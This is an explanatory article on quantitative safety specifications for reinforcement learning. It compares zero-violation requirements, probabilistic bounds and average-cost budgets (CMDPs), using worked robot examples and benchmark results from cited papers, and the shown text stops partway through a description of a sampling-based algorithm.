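# Quantitative safety specifications for reinforcement learning: cumulative cost, thresholds and violation probabilities

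## What a quantitative safety specification states

A quantitative safety specification measures how unsafe each run of a trained decision-making system was with a number, and limits the probability that this number exceeds a threshold. Engineers apply such specifications to systems trained by reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program learns a sequence of decisions by trial and error. Typical examples are robots, self-driving cars and controllers for energy storage. *PAS* (Singh and Easwaran, 2024), a paper on checking a finished system by running it many times in simulation, gives a compact version of such a specification.

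### The parts of a reinforcement learning problem

In their textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, Sutton and Barto divide the problem into an agent, which makes the decisions, and an environment, which is everything outside the agent. At each discrete time step, the agent observes the state of the environment and selects an action. One step later, it receives a reward, which is a single number, and enters a new state. One of their examples is a robot that collects empty cans in an office. The state is the charge of its battery, high or low. The actions are to search for cans, to wait for someone to bring one, or (when the charge is low) to recharge. Each can brings a reward of 1. If the battery runs flat and someone has to rescue the robot, the reward is −3.

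A policy is the rule by which the agent chooses an action in each state. Today it is usually a neural network. A policy can involve chance. For example, when the can robot's battery is low, its policy might be to recharge nine times out of ten and otherwise search. Learning adjusts the policy to maximize the total reward expected over a whole run.

One run of a policy from a starting state produces a trajectory, the sequence of states and actions τ = (s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, …). Two runs of the same policy generally differ, because chance enters through the starting state, through the policy's own choices and through the response of the environment. The probability of a given trajectory is the product of all of these:

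P(τ) = p(s_0) × Π π(a_t | s_t) T(s_{t+1} | s_t, a_t)

Here p is the distribution of starting states, π is the policy, and T is the transition model, which gives the probability of each next state given the current state and action. The formula assumes that nothing before the current state affects what comes next. Sutton and Barto treat this assumption, the Markov property, as a requirement on the state description, which must include everything about the past that affects the future. A decision problem with this structure is a Markov decision process (MDP).

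Nobody can write down T for a car in traffic, but developers often have a simulator, a program that takes a state and an action and returns a next state. They can use it to draw as many trajectories as they like from P(τ) without a formula for T. Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, credit simulators with most of the successes of reinforcement learning up to that time, since an agent in a simulator can try a bad action without meaningful consequences.

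### Why safety gets a number of its own

Sutton and Barto's can-collecting robot has safety built into its reward. The penalty for one rescue cancels the reward for three cans, so a robot that finds enough cans can run its battery flat quite often and still do well. Ray and colleagues object that a designer who puts safety into the reward has to guess the size of the penalty, because there is no way to check before training which penalty will produce the level of safety wanted. If the penalty is too small, the agent learns unsafe behaviour; if it is too severe, the agent may learn nothing. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), the public announcement of the same work, gives the example of a car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision, so reckless driving is profitable if the fares are high enough.

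The designer can set a limit directly on a cost signal that is separate from the reward. The cost c_t is a non-negative number assigned to unsafe behaviour at step t, and the simulator reports it alongside the reward at every step. In one of Singh and Easwaran's test environments, an agent has to go round a hazard to reach a goal, and each step inside the hazard has a cost of 10.

### The specification and its five parameters

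Singh and Easwaran turn the costs of a whole trajectory into one number, its unsafe value:

V_unsafe(τ) = Σ γ^t c_t, summed over the steps t = 0, 1, …, H − 1

The specification then reads: with confidence at least 1 − β,

P(V_unsafe(τ) ≤ α) ≥ 1 − ε

The tester has confidence 1 − β that a new run of the policy will have an unsafe value of at most α with probability at least 1 − ε.

The number applies to the run as a whole because some violations lie in the sequence of states, and labelling each state separately can miss them. *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees* (Prashant and Easwaran, 2026), a follow-up to the 2024 paper, gives the example of a vehicle whose average speed over some stretch exceeds a limit.

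The safety threshold α is the largest unsafe value that is acceptable for one run. The user sets it, and Singh and Easwaran describe typical values as domain-specific. α has meaning only relative to the scale of the costs, so if the simulator's designer doubles every cost, the user has to double α to keep the same requirement.

The discount factor γ and the horizon H are part of the decision problem, so in practice whoever formulates the problem sets them before any safety test begins. H is the number of steps that count. The cost at step t is multiplied by γ^t, so when γ is below 1, later costs weigh less than earlier ones. Reinforcement learning discounts rewards in the same way, which also keeps their sum finite when a run has no natural end. Costs and rewards can have different discount factors. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui,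 2024) gives the safety cost its own discount factor, while Singh and Easwaran apply the MDP's γ to costs as well.

The violation probability ε can be a result or a requirement. Singh and Easwaran compute it from test runs of a finished policy. Lu and Yi (2026), in *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates*, fix the allowed probability in advance and look for the policy with the most reward among those that stay within it. Their requirement is otherwise the same inequality, with an infinite horizon in place of H. A reader who sees "ε = 0.01" in a paper therefore has to check which kind it is.

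The tester chooses β, the accepted chance that the test sample leads to a false bound. Singh and Easwaran use a confidence of 0.99999, so β = 0.00001.

Authors in this field share the ideas much more than the letters. The same symbol can stand for a cost in one paper and for a probability in the next:

| Quantity | Singh and Easwaran | Lu and Yi | Ray and colleagues | Prashant and Easwaran |
|---|---|---|---|---|
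| Largest acceptable unsafe value | α | d | C | no symbol; each run gets a safe or unsafe label |
| Violation probability | ε | δ | d | ε |
| Chance that the bound is false | β | ζ | not used | δ |

Lu and Yi also use ε, but for a permitted shortfall in reward. Wachi and colleagues write ξ for the limit in most of their formulations, whether the limit is on a cost or a probability.

### Two probabilities that are easy to confuse

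Both ε and β are chances of something going wrong, but ε concerns the next run of the policy and β concerns the batch of runs that the tester happened to get.

Suppose a policy exceeds the threshold on 5% of its runs, and a tester runs it 50 times. The chance of seeing no violation is 0.95^50, or about 0.077. If thirteen testers independently ran the same policy 50 times each, about one would see no violations and might report a violation probability far below 5%. A sound method must state an ε large enough that such samples produce a false bound with probability at most β.

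Singh and Easwaran write the nesting out in full:

P^N( P(V_unsafe(τ) > α) ≤ ε ) ≥ 1 − β

The inner P ranges over one future trajectory, the outer P^N over the N independent trajectories of the test. (In their method the sample also determines the region of states that the guarantee covers, so the inner probability itself varies from one sample to another.)

High confidence therefore doesn't show that a policy is safe. Singh and Easwaran tested a deliberately undertrained navigation policy at confidence 0.99999, and its certified probability of safe behaviour was only about 0.2 with a threshold of α = 15 and about 0.72 with α = 30. A probability of safety also means little unless the threshold is known, since changing the threshold can change the probability this much.

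The test runs may come from a different distribution than the runs in deployment, because the simulator is inaccurate or the world has changed. Neither ε nor β covers this third source of error. Prashant and Easwaran assume that the two distributions match and call the assumption trivial. It does not seem trivial, since their own introduction lists differences between training and deployment among the obstacles to meeting safety constraints.

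### One run by hand, and then many

Take a delivery robot with Singh and Easwaran's cost of 10 for every step in a hazard, a threshold of α = 20 and a discount factor of γ = 0.99. On one run the robot strays into the hazard at step 30, is still there at steps 31 and 32, and then leaves. Every other step costs nothing. As long as the horizon H is at least 33, so that all three steps count, the unsafe value is

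10 × 0.99^30 + 10 × 0.99^31 + 10 × 0.99^32 = 7.40 + 7.32 + 7.25 = 21.97

This run violates the threshold because 21.97 is more than 20. If the robot had left the hazard one step sooner, the value would have been 14.72 and the run would have been acceptable. So at this point in the run, a threshold of α = 20 allows two steps in the hazard, though the same excursion much later would add less to the value.

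The result of one run does not settle whether the policy is acceptable. The user also needs a value of ε. With ε = 0.01, at most 1% of runs may violate the threshold, and the run just computed could be one of them. A policy exactly at this limit would produce 100 violating runs on average over 10,000 deliveries. If a tester certifies the policy with β = 0.00001, the full claim is that, with confidence 0.99999, at most 1% of runs have an unsafe value above 20.

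The 1% refers to the share of runs that exceed the threshold, regardless of by how much. If a robot enters the hazard at step 0 and never leaves, its unsafe value approaches 10 / (1 − 0.99) = 1,000 as the run gets longer, but that run counts the same as the one with an unsafe value of 21.97.

The 1% is also an average over starting states. If one start in every hundred puts the robot at a particular loading bay, and the robot always spends too long in the hazard from there but never from anywhere else, the policy meets the specification with ε = 0.01. Yet the violation probability is 100% for the people who work at that loading bay. A user who cares about them can state the requirement separately for each starting place, which means testing each one separately.

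Classical verification gives a yes-or-no answer to whether any trajectory from any starting state can enter an unsafe region. To prove that none can, engineers generally need the transition model and a list of the unsafe states. A quantitative specification instead states a probability, which a tester can support using only sampled runs and their costs, but it allows some runs to be unsafe.

People disagree about whether anyone should accept that, and about what exactly to limit. Wachi and colleagues review seven common ways of writing a safety constraint for reinforcement learning. Three views of what to require of a policy recur in this literature. The strictest is that the policy must never enter an unsafe state. A more permissive view allows costs as long as their average over all runs stays within a budget. The third, expressed by Singh and Easwaran's inequality, is that costly runs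 must be rare.

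## The view that unsafe states must never be entered

If every unsafe state has a positive cost, the strictest view amounts to the specification P(V_unsafe(τ) ≤ α) ≥ 1 − ε with α = 0 and ε = 0.

The view is most convincing for accidents whose harm cannot be repaired. Li, Kim and Herbert (2026), in *Safe Score Matching*, describe safety requirements for physical systems as ones "whose violation has no statistical remedy". A low accident rate across a fleet of cars does not help a pedestrian hit by one of them. Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025), in *SB-TRPO*, give the examples of a robot working near people and a self-driving car in a zone with a critical speed limit. They argue that when a cost represents a catastrophe, no positive amount of it is meaningfully acceptable.

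Zero also has practical advantages. Users have to change a positive α whenever the costs are rescaled, but they can leave a threshold of zero alone. Setting ε = 0 also rules out violations from every starting state that occurs with positive probability, whereas a policy with ε = 0.01 can concentrate all its violations on the people who work at one loading bay.

Wagner and colleagues also argue that a positive threshold conflates the problem specification with a hyperparameter, a setting that engineers tune to make training succeed. In Safety Gymnasium, the suite of simulated robot tasks that grew out of OpenAI's Safety Gym, the customary limit on the average cost of a run is 25. The amount of violation that an algorithm needs in order to learn anything differs greatly between tasks. Wagner and colleagues put it at around 17 on the hardest navigation tasks, around 10 on a task where a robot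 pushes a box, and well below 1 on the tasks with speed limits or a circular track. It also depends on the algorithm and the shape of the neural network. An engineer who raises the limit until training works has therefore changed the definition of safe behaviour to suit the optimiser, even though the hazards are the same.

### Proof by a region that no run leaves

Classical verification has to cover every trajectory from every starting state, using a model of the dynamics and a list of the unsafe states (the unsafe set). Whether anyone can write such a list for a complicated system is a separate difficulty. With continuous states there are infinitely many trajectories, so nobody can check them one at a time. Engineers look instead for a function B(s), called a barrier certificate, and check three facts about the region where B(s) ≥ 0:

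1. Every starting state lies in the region, and no unsafe state does.
2. From every state in the region, the next state under the policy is also in the region.
3. By induction, a run that starts in the region is still there after one step, after two, and after any number of steps, so it never reaches an unsafe state.

The second check involves a single step of the model, yet the conclusion covers runs of any length.

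A car that is approaching a wall at speed v and can brake at 5 m/s² needs v²/10 metres to stop, so a suitable certificate is B = d − v²/10, where d is the distance to the wall in metres. At 10 m/s, B is 2 when the car is 12 metres from the wall and −2 when it is 8 metres away. At 8 metres the car hasn't hit the wall yet, but it can no longer stop in time, so the region has to exclude states from which a collision is unavoidable as well as unsafe states. Under full braking, the distance to the wall and the braking distance shrink at the same rate, so B stays constant and a car that starts with B ≥ 0 never hits the wall.

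A certificate can also restrict a policy that someone has yet to train. Yun, Li and Azizan (2026), in *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, describe the usual condition, which limits how fast B may fall according to how much of it is left. In its simplest form the condition is

dB/dt + κB ≥ 0

with a positive constant κ. With κ = 1 per second and a speed of 10 m/s, the car may still accelerate at up to 2.5 m/s² when it is 25 metres from the wall. At 12 metres it has to brake at 4 m/s² or more, and at 10 metres it has to brake fully. A filter between the policy and the brakes can replace any forbidden action with the nearest permitted one.

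For the car, B can be worked out with school physics. For a machine with many state variables, finding and checking such a function quickly becomes impractical, and Yun and colleagues add that methods built on certificates often make the machine overly cautious. They certify only a small region around an equilibrium and train a backup policy that steers the system back to it. They permit an action only if the backup policy could still return the system there within a fixed time without passing through an unsafe state. They report 100% safety and better performance than every method they compared in tests on keeping a simple vehicle in its lane and on an aerobatic manoeuvre by a quadrotor with ten state variables.

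Ten is a lot for a method that comes with a proof, but Wagner and colleagues' simulated robots have up to 88. The proof also assumes known, deterministic equations of motion. Singh and Easwaran assume only a simulator and fit a region to sampled runs, which gives a probability rather than a proof.

### Shields and reachability values

A shield is a program that restricts the agent's actions, during training as well as afterwards. Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, build theirs from a number m(s) for every state: the lowest probability of ever reaching an unsafe state from s that any policy can achieve. It is 1 in an unsafe state, and elsewhere

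m(s) = min over actions a of Σ T(s′ | s, a) m(s′)

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′. Repeated application of this equation moves the danger backwards from the unsafe states to the states that lead to them. If the requirement is zero probability, the shield blocks every action that could lead to a state with m above zero. From any state with m = 0 at least one action survives, so the agent never gets stuck. It is free to choose among the surviving actions, and any reinforcement learning algorithm can train it behind the shield.

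Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, the method on which Li and colleagues build, grades states by the worst moment still to come. Their function h(s) is positive when the state violates the constraint, and a larger value means a worse violation. The value of a run is the largest h along it, so a run with h equal to −3, −1, 2 and −2 has the value 2. It is zero or less exactly when no step violates the constraint. For the best possible policy the value obeys

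V*(s) = min over actions a of max{ h(s), V*(next state after s and a) }

The states with V* ≤ 0 form the largest region in which some policy can keep the system forever. −V* is therefore a barrier function, and no other barrier function has a larger region.

Li and colleagues train a neural network to estimate this value from experience, without needing the equations of motion. Where the estimate is zero or less, they train the policy for reward, using only actions that the network classifies as safe. Elsewhere, they train the policy to reduce the worst future violation. The network can be wrong, so the method no longer proves safety. They show that if the network's error never exceeded a known amount, a safety margin of that size would prevent it from classifying an unsafe state as safe. But they have no such bound, and their experiments use a margin of zero. Their analysis also assumes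 deterministic dynamics.

### Why an expected cost of zero means no cost at all

Most algorithms for safe reinforcement learning limit the average discounted cost of a run. Wagner and colleagues use these algorithms for the stricter requirement by setting the limit to zero:

E[ Σ γ^t c_t ] = 0

An average usually gives little information about individual runs, but if the expected discounted cost is zero, the probability that a run incurs any cost is also zero. Suppose the policy had a positive probability of incurring a cost at step t. Because costs are never negative and γ is above zero, the mean of γ^t c_t would be positive. No other term in the sum could cancel it, because none is negative, so the total would be positive, which contradicts the equation. The probability of a cost is therefore zero at every step, and so zero over the whole run.

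Both assumptions matter. If costs could be negative, a policy could offset the cost of a collision with negative costs from careful driving. If γ were 0, only the first step would count. When both assumptions hold, the size of γ makes no difference. For example, when γ = 0.99, a one-in-a-million chance of a cost of 10 at step 500 adds less than a ten-millionth to the average, but the equation still no longer holds.

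The equivalence fails if the average is even slightly above zero. Suppose touching a hazard costs 1, and the average discounted cost is 0.001. With γ = 0.99, about 15% of runs could still touch the hazard once at step 500. An engineer can therefore conclude much less from a training run that ends with a cost close to zero than from one that ends at exactly zero.

### How close trained policies come to zero

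Wagner and colleagues used seven Safety Gymnasium tasks to test how close a policy can get to zero cost when it is trained to reach it. In five of the tasks, a simple two-dimensional robot or a car has to circle inside boundaries, push a box or reach a goal, at the difficulty level with the most hazards. In the other two, a hopping robot and a swimming robot have to move forward under a speed limit. They trained each policy for 20 million steps, repeated the training with five random seeds, and gave ten existing algorithms a cost limit of zero.

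One of these was Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO). Whenever the policy is over its cost limit, CPO ignores reward and only reduces cost. With a limit of zero, the policy can be over the limit most of the time. In videos of the car task with a goal, the cars trained by CPO and by a variant called C-TRPO tended to avoid the area with the goal and the hazards.

The new algorithm, SB-TRPO, requires each update to achieve only a fixed fraction (75% in the main experiments) of the largest cost reduction available from a small change to the policy, and uses the remaining freedom to raise the reward. Wagner and colleagues prove that the cost converges to the lowest attainable value and the reward to the best possible at that cost. The proof assumes finitely many states and actions and exact updates, and the networks in the experiments satisfy neither condition.

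They report the share of runs that finished with no cost at all:

| Task | Runs without any violation, SB-TRPO | Mean cost per run, SB-TRPO | Runs without any violation, safest algorithm on the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car, circle | 99% | 0.28 | 99% |
| Point robot, push | 79% | 8.0 | 84% |
| Car, push | 71% | 14 | 93% |
| Point robot, goal | 68% | 18 | 88% |
| Car, goal | 66% | 18 | 89% |
| Hopper, speed limit | 100% (rounded) | 0.00028 | 100% (rounded) |
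| Swimmer, speed limit | 98% | 0.87 | 99% |

On the four push and goal tasks, even the safest algorithm violated the constraint in 7% to 16% of runs. It also earned a negative reward on all four, so it had not learned to do them. SB-TRPO earned a positive reward on all seven tasks, but a third of its runs on the car's goal task included a violation, and these violations weren't slight. The mean cost over all runs was 18, but two thirds of the runs had zero cost, so the rest averaged roughly 53.

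These figures support the zero-tolerance view in one respect, because SB-TRPO's average cost would meet the customary limit of 25 on every task, including the one where a third of the runs were unsafe. They also show how far a policy trained for zero cost can be from achieving it. Wagner and colleagues attribute this gap to noisy estimates and a sparse cost signal. A robot incurs a cost only when it touches a hazard, so it learns nothing from a near miss. They recommend additional safeguards at deployment.

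Wagner and colleagues also ran four of the older algorithms with a limit of 15 instead of 0. On the swimmer task, CPO's share of violation-free runs fell from 99% to 0.1%, so the policy used the full allowance. They conclude that on the easier tasks the looser limit reduced safety without much gain in reward. Their results for the car on the circle don't quite fit this conclusion, because CPO's violation-free share fell from 99% to 54% but its reward rose from 0.96 to 8.3, even though the measure counts unsafe runs as zero reward.

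Aiming for zero doesn't get rid of tuning either. When Wagner and colleagues varied the required fraction of cost reduction between 60% and 90%, higher values gave safer policies and lower values gave more reward, with a nearly linear trade-off. Somebody still has to choose the fraction, but that choice no longer decides which behaviour counts as safe. I think this is the strongest part of their argument.

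Li and colleagues argue more directly against averages, because a policy can satisfy a limit on expected cost while individual runs break the constraint. They compared their method with four others on two Safety Gymnasium tasks with speed limits, where the cost is the number of steps over the speed limit in a 1,000-step run. On the task with the running robot HalfCheetah, their policies had a mean cost of 0.0 after rounding. CAL and ALGD, two methods trained to keep average cost within 25, had mean costs of 28.3 and 42.0 and earned slightly less reward. On the swimmer task, their policies had a mean cost of 0.5, compared with 27.9 for CAL and 6.5 for ALGD, though ALGD earned slightly more reward.

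The state-wise requirement alone may not explain these results. RAC, an older method that also uses reachability values, had a mean cost of 391.7 on HalfCheetah because two of its five training runs produced policies that exceeded the limit at almost every step. Speed limits are also the easy case in Wagner and colleagues' results, where several algorithms got close to zero.

### Noise and finite tests

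Suppose a delivery robot's position shifts slightly at random at every step, and the shift follows a normal distribution. The distribution is unbounded, so a shift large enough to push the robot into a hazard is always possible. If the robot always stays five standard deviations away, the chance of entering the hazard is about 0.00000029 per step, or about 0.03% over a delivery of 1,000 steps. Over 10,000 such deliveries, the robot would enter the hazard about three times on average. Keeping a greater distance lowers the probability, but no policy can make it zero.

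Longer runs make this worse. If the chance of a violation is at least some fixed δ > 0 at every step, wherever the robot goes, then the probability of completing t steps without a violation is at most (1 − δ)^t. This bound shrinks towards zero as t grows, so on an endless run every policy eventually leads to a violation with probability 1.

A defender of zero tolerance can answer that real disturbances have limits. An engineer can assume a maximum wind speed and prove that the aircraft stays safe in any wind up to that speed. This guarantee is useful, but it holds only if the wind stays within the assumed maximum, and how often the wind exceeds it is a question of probability.

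Testing can't establish a probability of zero either, because an unsafe policy can pass any finite number of runs by luck. In Li and colleagues' experiments with a simulated quadrotor, 2.2% of 500 test runs included a violation under the default settings. With a more thorough search for safe actions during training, none of the 500 runs did, but the quadrotor flew less accurately. But a policy that fails on average once in 200 runs would still pass the same test about 8% of the time. Only a proof could rule out such a policy, and a proof applies to a model of the machine, which engineers can check against the real machine with only a finite number of measurements.

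### Keeping the unsafe set and giving up the zero probability

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues keep the strict definition of an unsafe run, any run that enters an unsafe state, but allow such runs with a probability of up to ε. Their shield gives the agent a risk allowance that starts at ε. Whenever the agent acts, it also assigns a new allowance to each possible next state. The average of the new allowances, weighted by the probability of each next state, must not exceed the current allowance, and no state s may receive less than m(s), the lowest risk achievable from s.

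Suppose the allowance is 0.01 and an action has a 0.005 chance of dropping the robot into a pit. The pit is unsafe, so its allowance has to be 1, which uses up 0.005 of the current allowance. If the robot doesn't fall, about 0.005 is left for the rest of the run. An action with a 0.02 chance of a fall is too risky to take with certainty, but the robot could take it with probability one half if the alternative were perfectly safe. The guarantee holds because the allowance never rises on average and equals 1 in every unsafe state, so the probability of reaching one can't exceed the initial allowance ε.

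The calculation also lets the user identify an impossible requirement before any training. If m at the starting state is above ε, no policy can meet the bound.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested the shield with bounds between 0.001 and 0.05. In one task, with a bound of 0.01, an agent must get past lava on a grid where 4% of its moves go in a random wrong direction. An ordinary agent quickly learned to go straight ahead, which is too dangerous. The shielded agent took much longer but found the safer route, and it stayed within its bound during and after training. The largest task, a version of Pac-Man, had more than 100,000 states even after they left out everything irrelevant to safety. The guarantee requires a finite problem and known probabilities for every transition that matters to safety, an assumption they call strong.

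The other reply is to treat zero as a training target without guaranteeing that the policy reaches it. In practice, Wagner and colleagues and Li and colleagues both do this, training for zero violations and then measuring how many remain. Measured this way, SB-TRPO's result on the car's goal task is a quantitative specification with α = 0 and an estimated ε of about 0.34.

The strict view combines two demands, α = 0 and ε = 0, which both replies separate. Wagner and colleagues' objection to positive thresholds supports α = 0 for catastrophic costs, but it doesn't show that ε = 0 is attainable, and noise often makes it unattainable. They could fairly object that ε is also an arbitrary level of acceptable risk. But ε is a share of runs, which people outside the laboratory can understand and dispute, and it doesn't change when a designer rescales the costs or an optimiser learns poorly.

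The case for α = 0 depends on what the cost represents. Wagner and colleagues accept positive limits for what they call soft constraints, such as wear on a machine or the charge in a robot's battery. A robot that may never use any charge can't move, so it makes sense to limit costs of this kind rather than forbid them.

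## The view that average cumulative cost must stay within a budget

For a cost such as battery charge, a designer can give the average run a budget d and look for the policy that earns the most reward within it:

maximize E[ Σ γ^t r_t ] subject to E[ V_unsafe(τ) ] ≤ d

Here r_t is the reward at step t, and E is the average over all trajectories the policy can produce. A Markov decision process with this condition is called a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). It can have several costs, each with its own budget. The budget d differs from the safety threshold α, which limits a single run.

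Suppose a delivery robot can choose between two routes. The short route earns a reward of 10 but includes 40 steps in a hazard, each with a cost of 1. The long route earns 6 and avoids the hazard. Costs are not discounted, and the budget is 25, so the robot can't always take the short route. The best policy picks the short route at random on 62.5% of runs, which gives an average cost of exactly 25 and an average reward of 8.5. This policy satisfies the constraint even though 62.5% of its runs exceed the budget, with a cost of 40 each.

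### Why the CMDP became the standard form

The usual reference for the theory of constrained Markov decision processes (CMDPs) is Eitan Altman's 1999 textbook *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*. In *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Chow, Nachum and colleagues wrote that CMDPs had not been very popular in reinforcement learning, partly because it was unclear how to extend the classical solution to unknown dynamics or very large state spaces. A year later, Ray and colleagues called the CMDP the de facto standard for describing which policies satisfy a constraint, and proposed that research on safe exploration standardize on constrained reinforcement learning.

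Much of the appeal is mathematical. Expected cost obeys the same recursion as expected reward. If C(s) is the expected discounted cost of a run that starts in state s, then

C(s) = Σ_a π(a | s) [ c(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ T(s′ | s, a) C(s′) ]

In words, the expected cost from a state is the cost of the next step plus the discounted expected cost from the state that follows. Replacing c with the reward gives the equation that most reinforcement learning algorithms rely on, so an engineer with a neural network that estimates future reward can train a second one the same way to estimate future cost. No such equation using only the state exists for the probability of exceeding a threshold, because that probability also depends on how much cost the run has already incurred.

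When the number of states is finite and T is known, the whole problem becomes a linear programme, a type of optimization problem that standard software solves exactly. The trick is to choose visit frequencies instead of a policy. Let x(s, a) be the expected discounted number of times that the agent takes action a in state s. The expected cost is then

E[ V_unsafe(τ) ] = Σ x(s, a) c(s, a)

and the expected reward is the same sum with rewards in place of costs. The frequencies can't be negative, and they have to be consistent with the dynamics. On an endless run this means that for every state s′

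Σ_a x(s′, a) = p(s′) + γ Σ_{s, a} T(s′ | s, a) x(s, a)

so the agent visits a state only as often as it starts there or arrives from elsewhere. Every one of these expressions is linear in x. Dividing x(s, a) by the total for state s gives the probability with which the best policy takes action a there. For the delivery robot, the solution is 0.625 for the short route and 0.375 for the long one.

### Training with a price on cost

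Without a known T, engineers often use a Lagrange multiplier λ, which acts as a price in reward for each unit of cost. In Ray and colleagues' version, the algorithm looks for the policy that maximizes, and the λ ≥ 0 that minimizes,

E[ Σ γ^t r_t ] − λ ( E[ V_unsafe(τ) ] − d )

As long as λ stays fixed, this is ordinary reinforcement learning with the reward r_t − λc_t, because no policy can change the constant λd. The multiplier is therefore the same penalty that a designer would otherwise have to guess. During training the algorithm adjusts it after each batch of runs:

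λ ← max( 0, λ + η × (average cost of the batch − d) )

where η is a small step size.

Take η = 0.001 and let the robot start with λ = 0.05. After the penalty, the short route is worth 10 − 0.05 × 40 = 8 and the long route is still worth 6, so the robot learns to take the short one, at an average cost of 40. The update gives

λ = 0.05 + 0.001 × (40 − 25) = 0.065

The short route is now worth 7.4, which is still better than the long route. Three more updates raise λ to 0.110, and the short route is then worth only 5.6. The robot switches to the long route, its average cost falls to 0, and the next update lowers λ to 0.085, which makes the short route better again.

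At λ = 0.1, the routes and any mixture of them are equally good, so finding the right λ doesn't by itself produce the mixture that fits the budget. Over many updates the average cost approaches 25, although each policy along the way has a cost of either 40 or 0. A neural network's policy usually changes more gradually than this robot's, but Chow and colleagues report that Lagrangian training is prone to numerical instability. They add that it makes the policy safe only in the limit, with little assurance about the policies the agent follows during training.

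Ray and colleagues tested the approach on the 18 constrained tasks in Safety Gym, with three random seeds per task. They added a multiplier to PPO and TRPO, two widely used reinforcement learning algorithms, and compared both with CPO. The results below are relative to PPO without any constraint:

| Algorithm | Reward | Average cost in excess of the budget |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, no constraint | 1.00 | 1.00 |
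| PPO with a multiplier | 0.24 | 0.026 |
| TRPO with a multiplier | 0.33 | 0.018 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The multiplier removed about 97% or more of the excess cost, but also at least two thirds of the reward. It left almost no reward on the tasks with a four-legged robot, even though the same robot learned to walk well without a constraint. CPO kept most of the reward but also most of the excess cost, which Ray and colleagues attribute to approximation errors.

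### The case for limiting the average

Some arguments for a CMDP are arguments for keeping reward and cost separate. Ray and colleagues conjecture that cost functions transfer between tasks better than reward functions do. For example, a cost for hitting a person applies to any job a robot does, while a reward for assembling one product is of little use for assembling another. They also argue that safety requirements usually have a saturation point, below which reducing cost further doesn't make the system meaningfully safer. A budget can be set at that point, whereas maximizing a weighted sum of reward and cost means trading one for the other at every level of cost. Both arguments would also support a limit on the cost of individual runs.

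The argument for limiting the average is that it determines the total over many runs. If a robot's joints wear by 25 units per run on average, 10,000 independent runs wear them by about 250,000 units, whether each run contributes 25 or a few contribute thousands, so the owner has to replace the joints equally often. The same holds for an electricity bill. Ray and colleagues use the average cost per step to measure safety during training for a similar reason, which is that equal sums of costs typically correspond to equal amounts of risk.

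This premise is much less plausible for collisions. In *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024) object that a limit on expected cost treats rare severe events as equal to frequent mild ones. They propose measuring severity by the expected maximum number of consecutive steps with a cost. A robot that clips a hazard for one step on 25 separate occasions has the same total cost, 25, as a robot that stays inside a hazard for 25 steps in a row, but its longest run of steps with a cost is 1 rather than 25.

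A designer can answer part of this objection by choosing a better cost. In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a remote-controlled race car to reach a target behind an obstacle made of tyres. Their cost is the kinetic energy the car loses in collisions. Kinetic energy grows with the square of speed, so hitting the tyres at twice the speed and coming to a complete stop incurs four times the cost. They set the budget at 15 to allow minor contacts while penalizing large collisions. Limiting the average over runs seems reasonable for a toy-sized car and a pile of tyres. But whatever the cost function, such a limit still permits one hard crash if enough other runs are clean.

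### What a budget of 25 means

The customary budget of 25 comes from Ray and colleagues' experiments with Safety Gym. A run lasts 1,000 steps, and the simulator assigns a cost of 1 to each step on which the robot does anything unsafe. This includes entering a hazard (a circle on the ground with no physical effect), touching a fragile vase or a pillar, pressing the wrong button, and colliding with a moving object. Ray and colleagues add up the costs without discounting and set d = 25, so runs may average up to 25 unsafe steps, or 2.5% of their length.

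Cost therefore measures how long violations last, regardless of their severity. A robot that knocks over a vase while standing in a hazard incurs a cost of 1 for that step, the same as a robot whose edge overlaps the hazard. If 39 of 40 runs incur no cost and the robot spends all of the fortieth in a hazard, the average cost is exactly 25.

Ray and colleagues list the number among the hyperparameters of their experiments, alongside the size of the neural networks, and do not derive it from any safety requirement. They leave the choice of threshold to each system's designer. Later researchers have often kept the number. *Safe CoR* (2024), which combines safe reinforcement learning with imitation of expert behaviour, uses a limit of 0.025, or 25 unsafe steps in 1,000, in its goal-reaching task and 0.02 in its button-pressing task.

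Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023) rebuilt the suite as *Safety-Gymnasium* after the software connecting it to its physics simulator stopped receiving updates. They kept the three original robots and added new robots, tasks and constraints, including speed limits. A budget of 25 can therefore mean 25 steps of touching obstacles in one task and 25 steps of exceeding the speed limit in another, and there is no evidence that the two are equally dangerous. Wagner and colleagues avoided this question by setting the budget to zero.

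### High probability of what?

Researchers sometimes attach a high probability to an average budget, and it is easy to mistake the result for a statement about individual runs. Vignola and colleagues prove a guarantee of the form

P_learning( E[ V_unsafe(τ) ] ≤ d for every policy that the agent executes ) ≥ 1 − β

They write 2δ for β. The outer probability covers the randomness of the learning process, such as which data the agent collects. The quantity inside the brackets is an average over runs. In Singh and Easwaran's guarantee, it is instead the probability that a single run stays within α.

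Even if the delivery robot's designer knows with confidence 0.999 that its expected cost is at most 25, the next run can still have a cost of 40 with probability 0.625. Raising the confidence to 0.999999 would not change that probability. Vignola and colleagues state that they limit the expected cost and do not guarantee that every run stays within d. Other papers are less explicit. *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Miyaguchi and colleagues, 2025) describes its method as guaranteeing safety with high probability, but defines a safe policy as one whose expected cost is below the threshold.

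Vignola and colleagues' guarantee does have a strength that Lagrangian training lacks, because it covers every policy that the agent tries while learning. The agent starts without knowing the exact dynamics. It models them with a Gaussian process, a statistical method that fits a whole distribution of possible functions to the data. The algorithm then proceeds as follows:

1. Before training, it draws a number of candidate dynamics from the Gaussian process. With enough draws, at least one is very likely to be close to the true dynamics.
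2. Before each run, it trims the candidates to fit the data collected so far.
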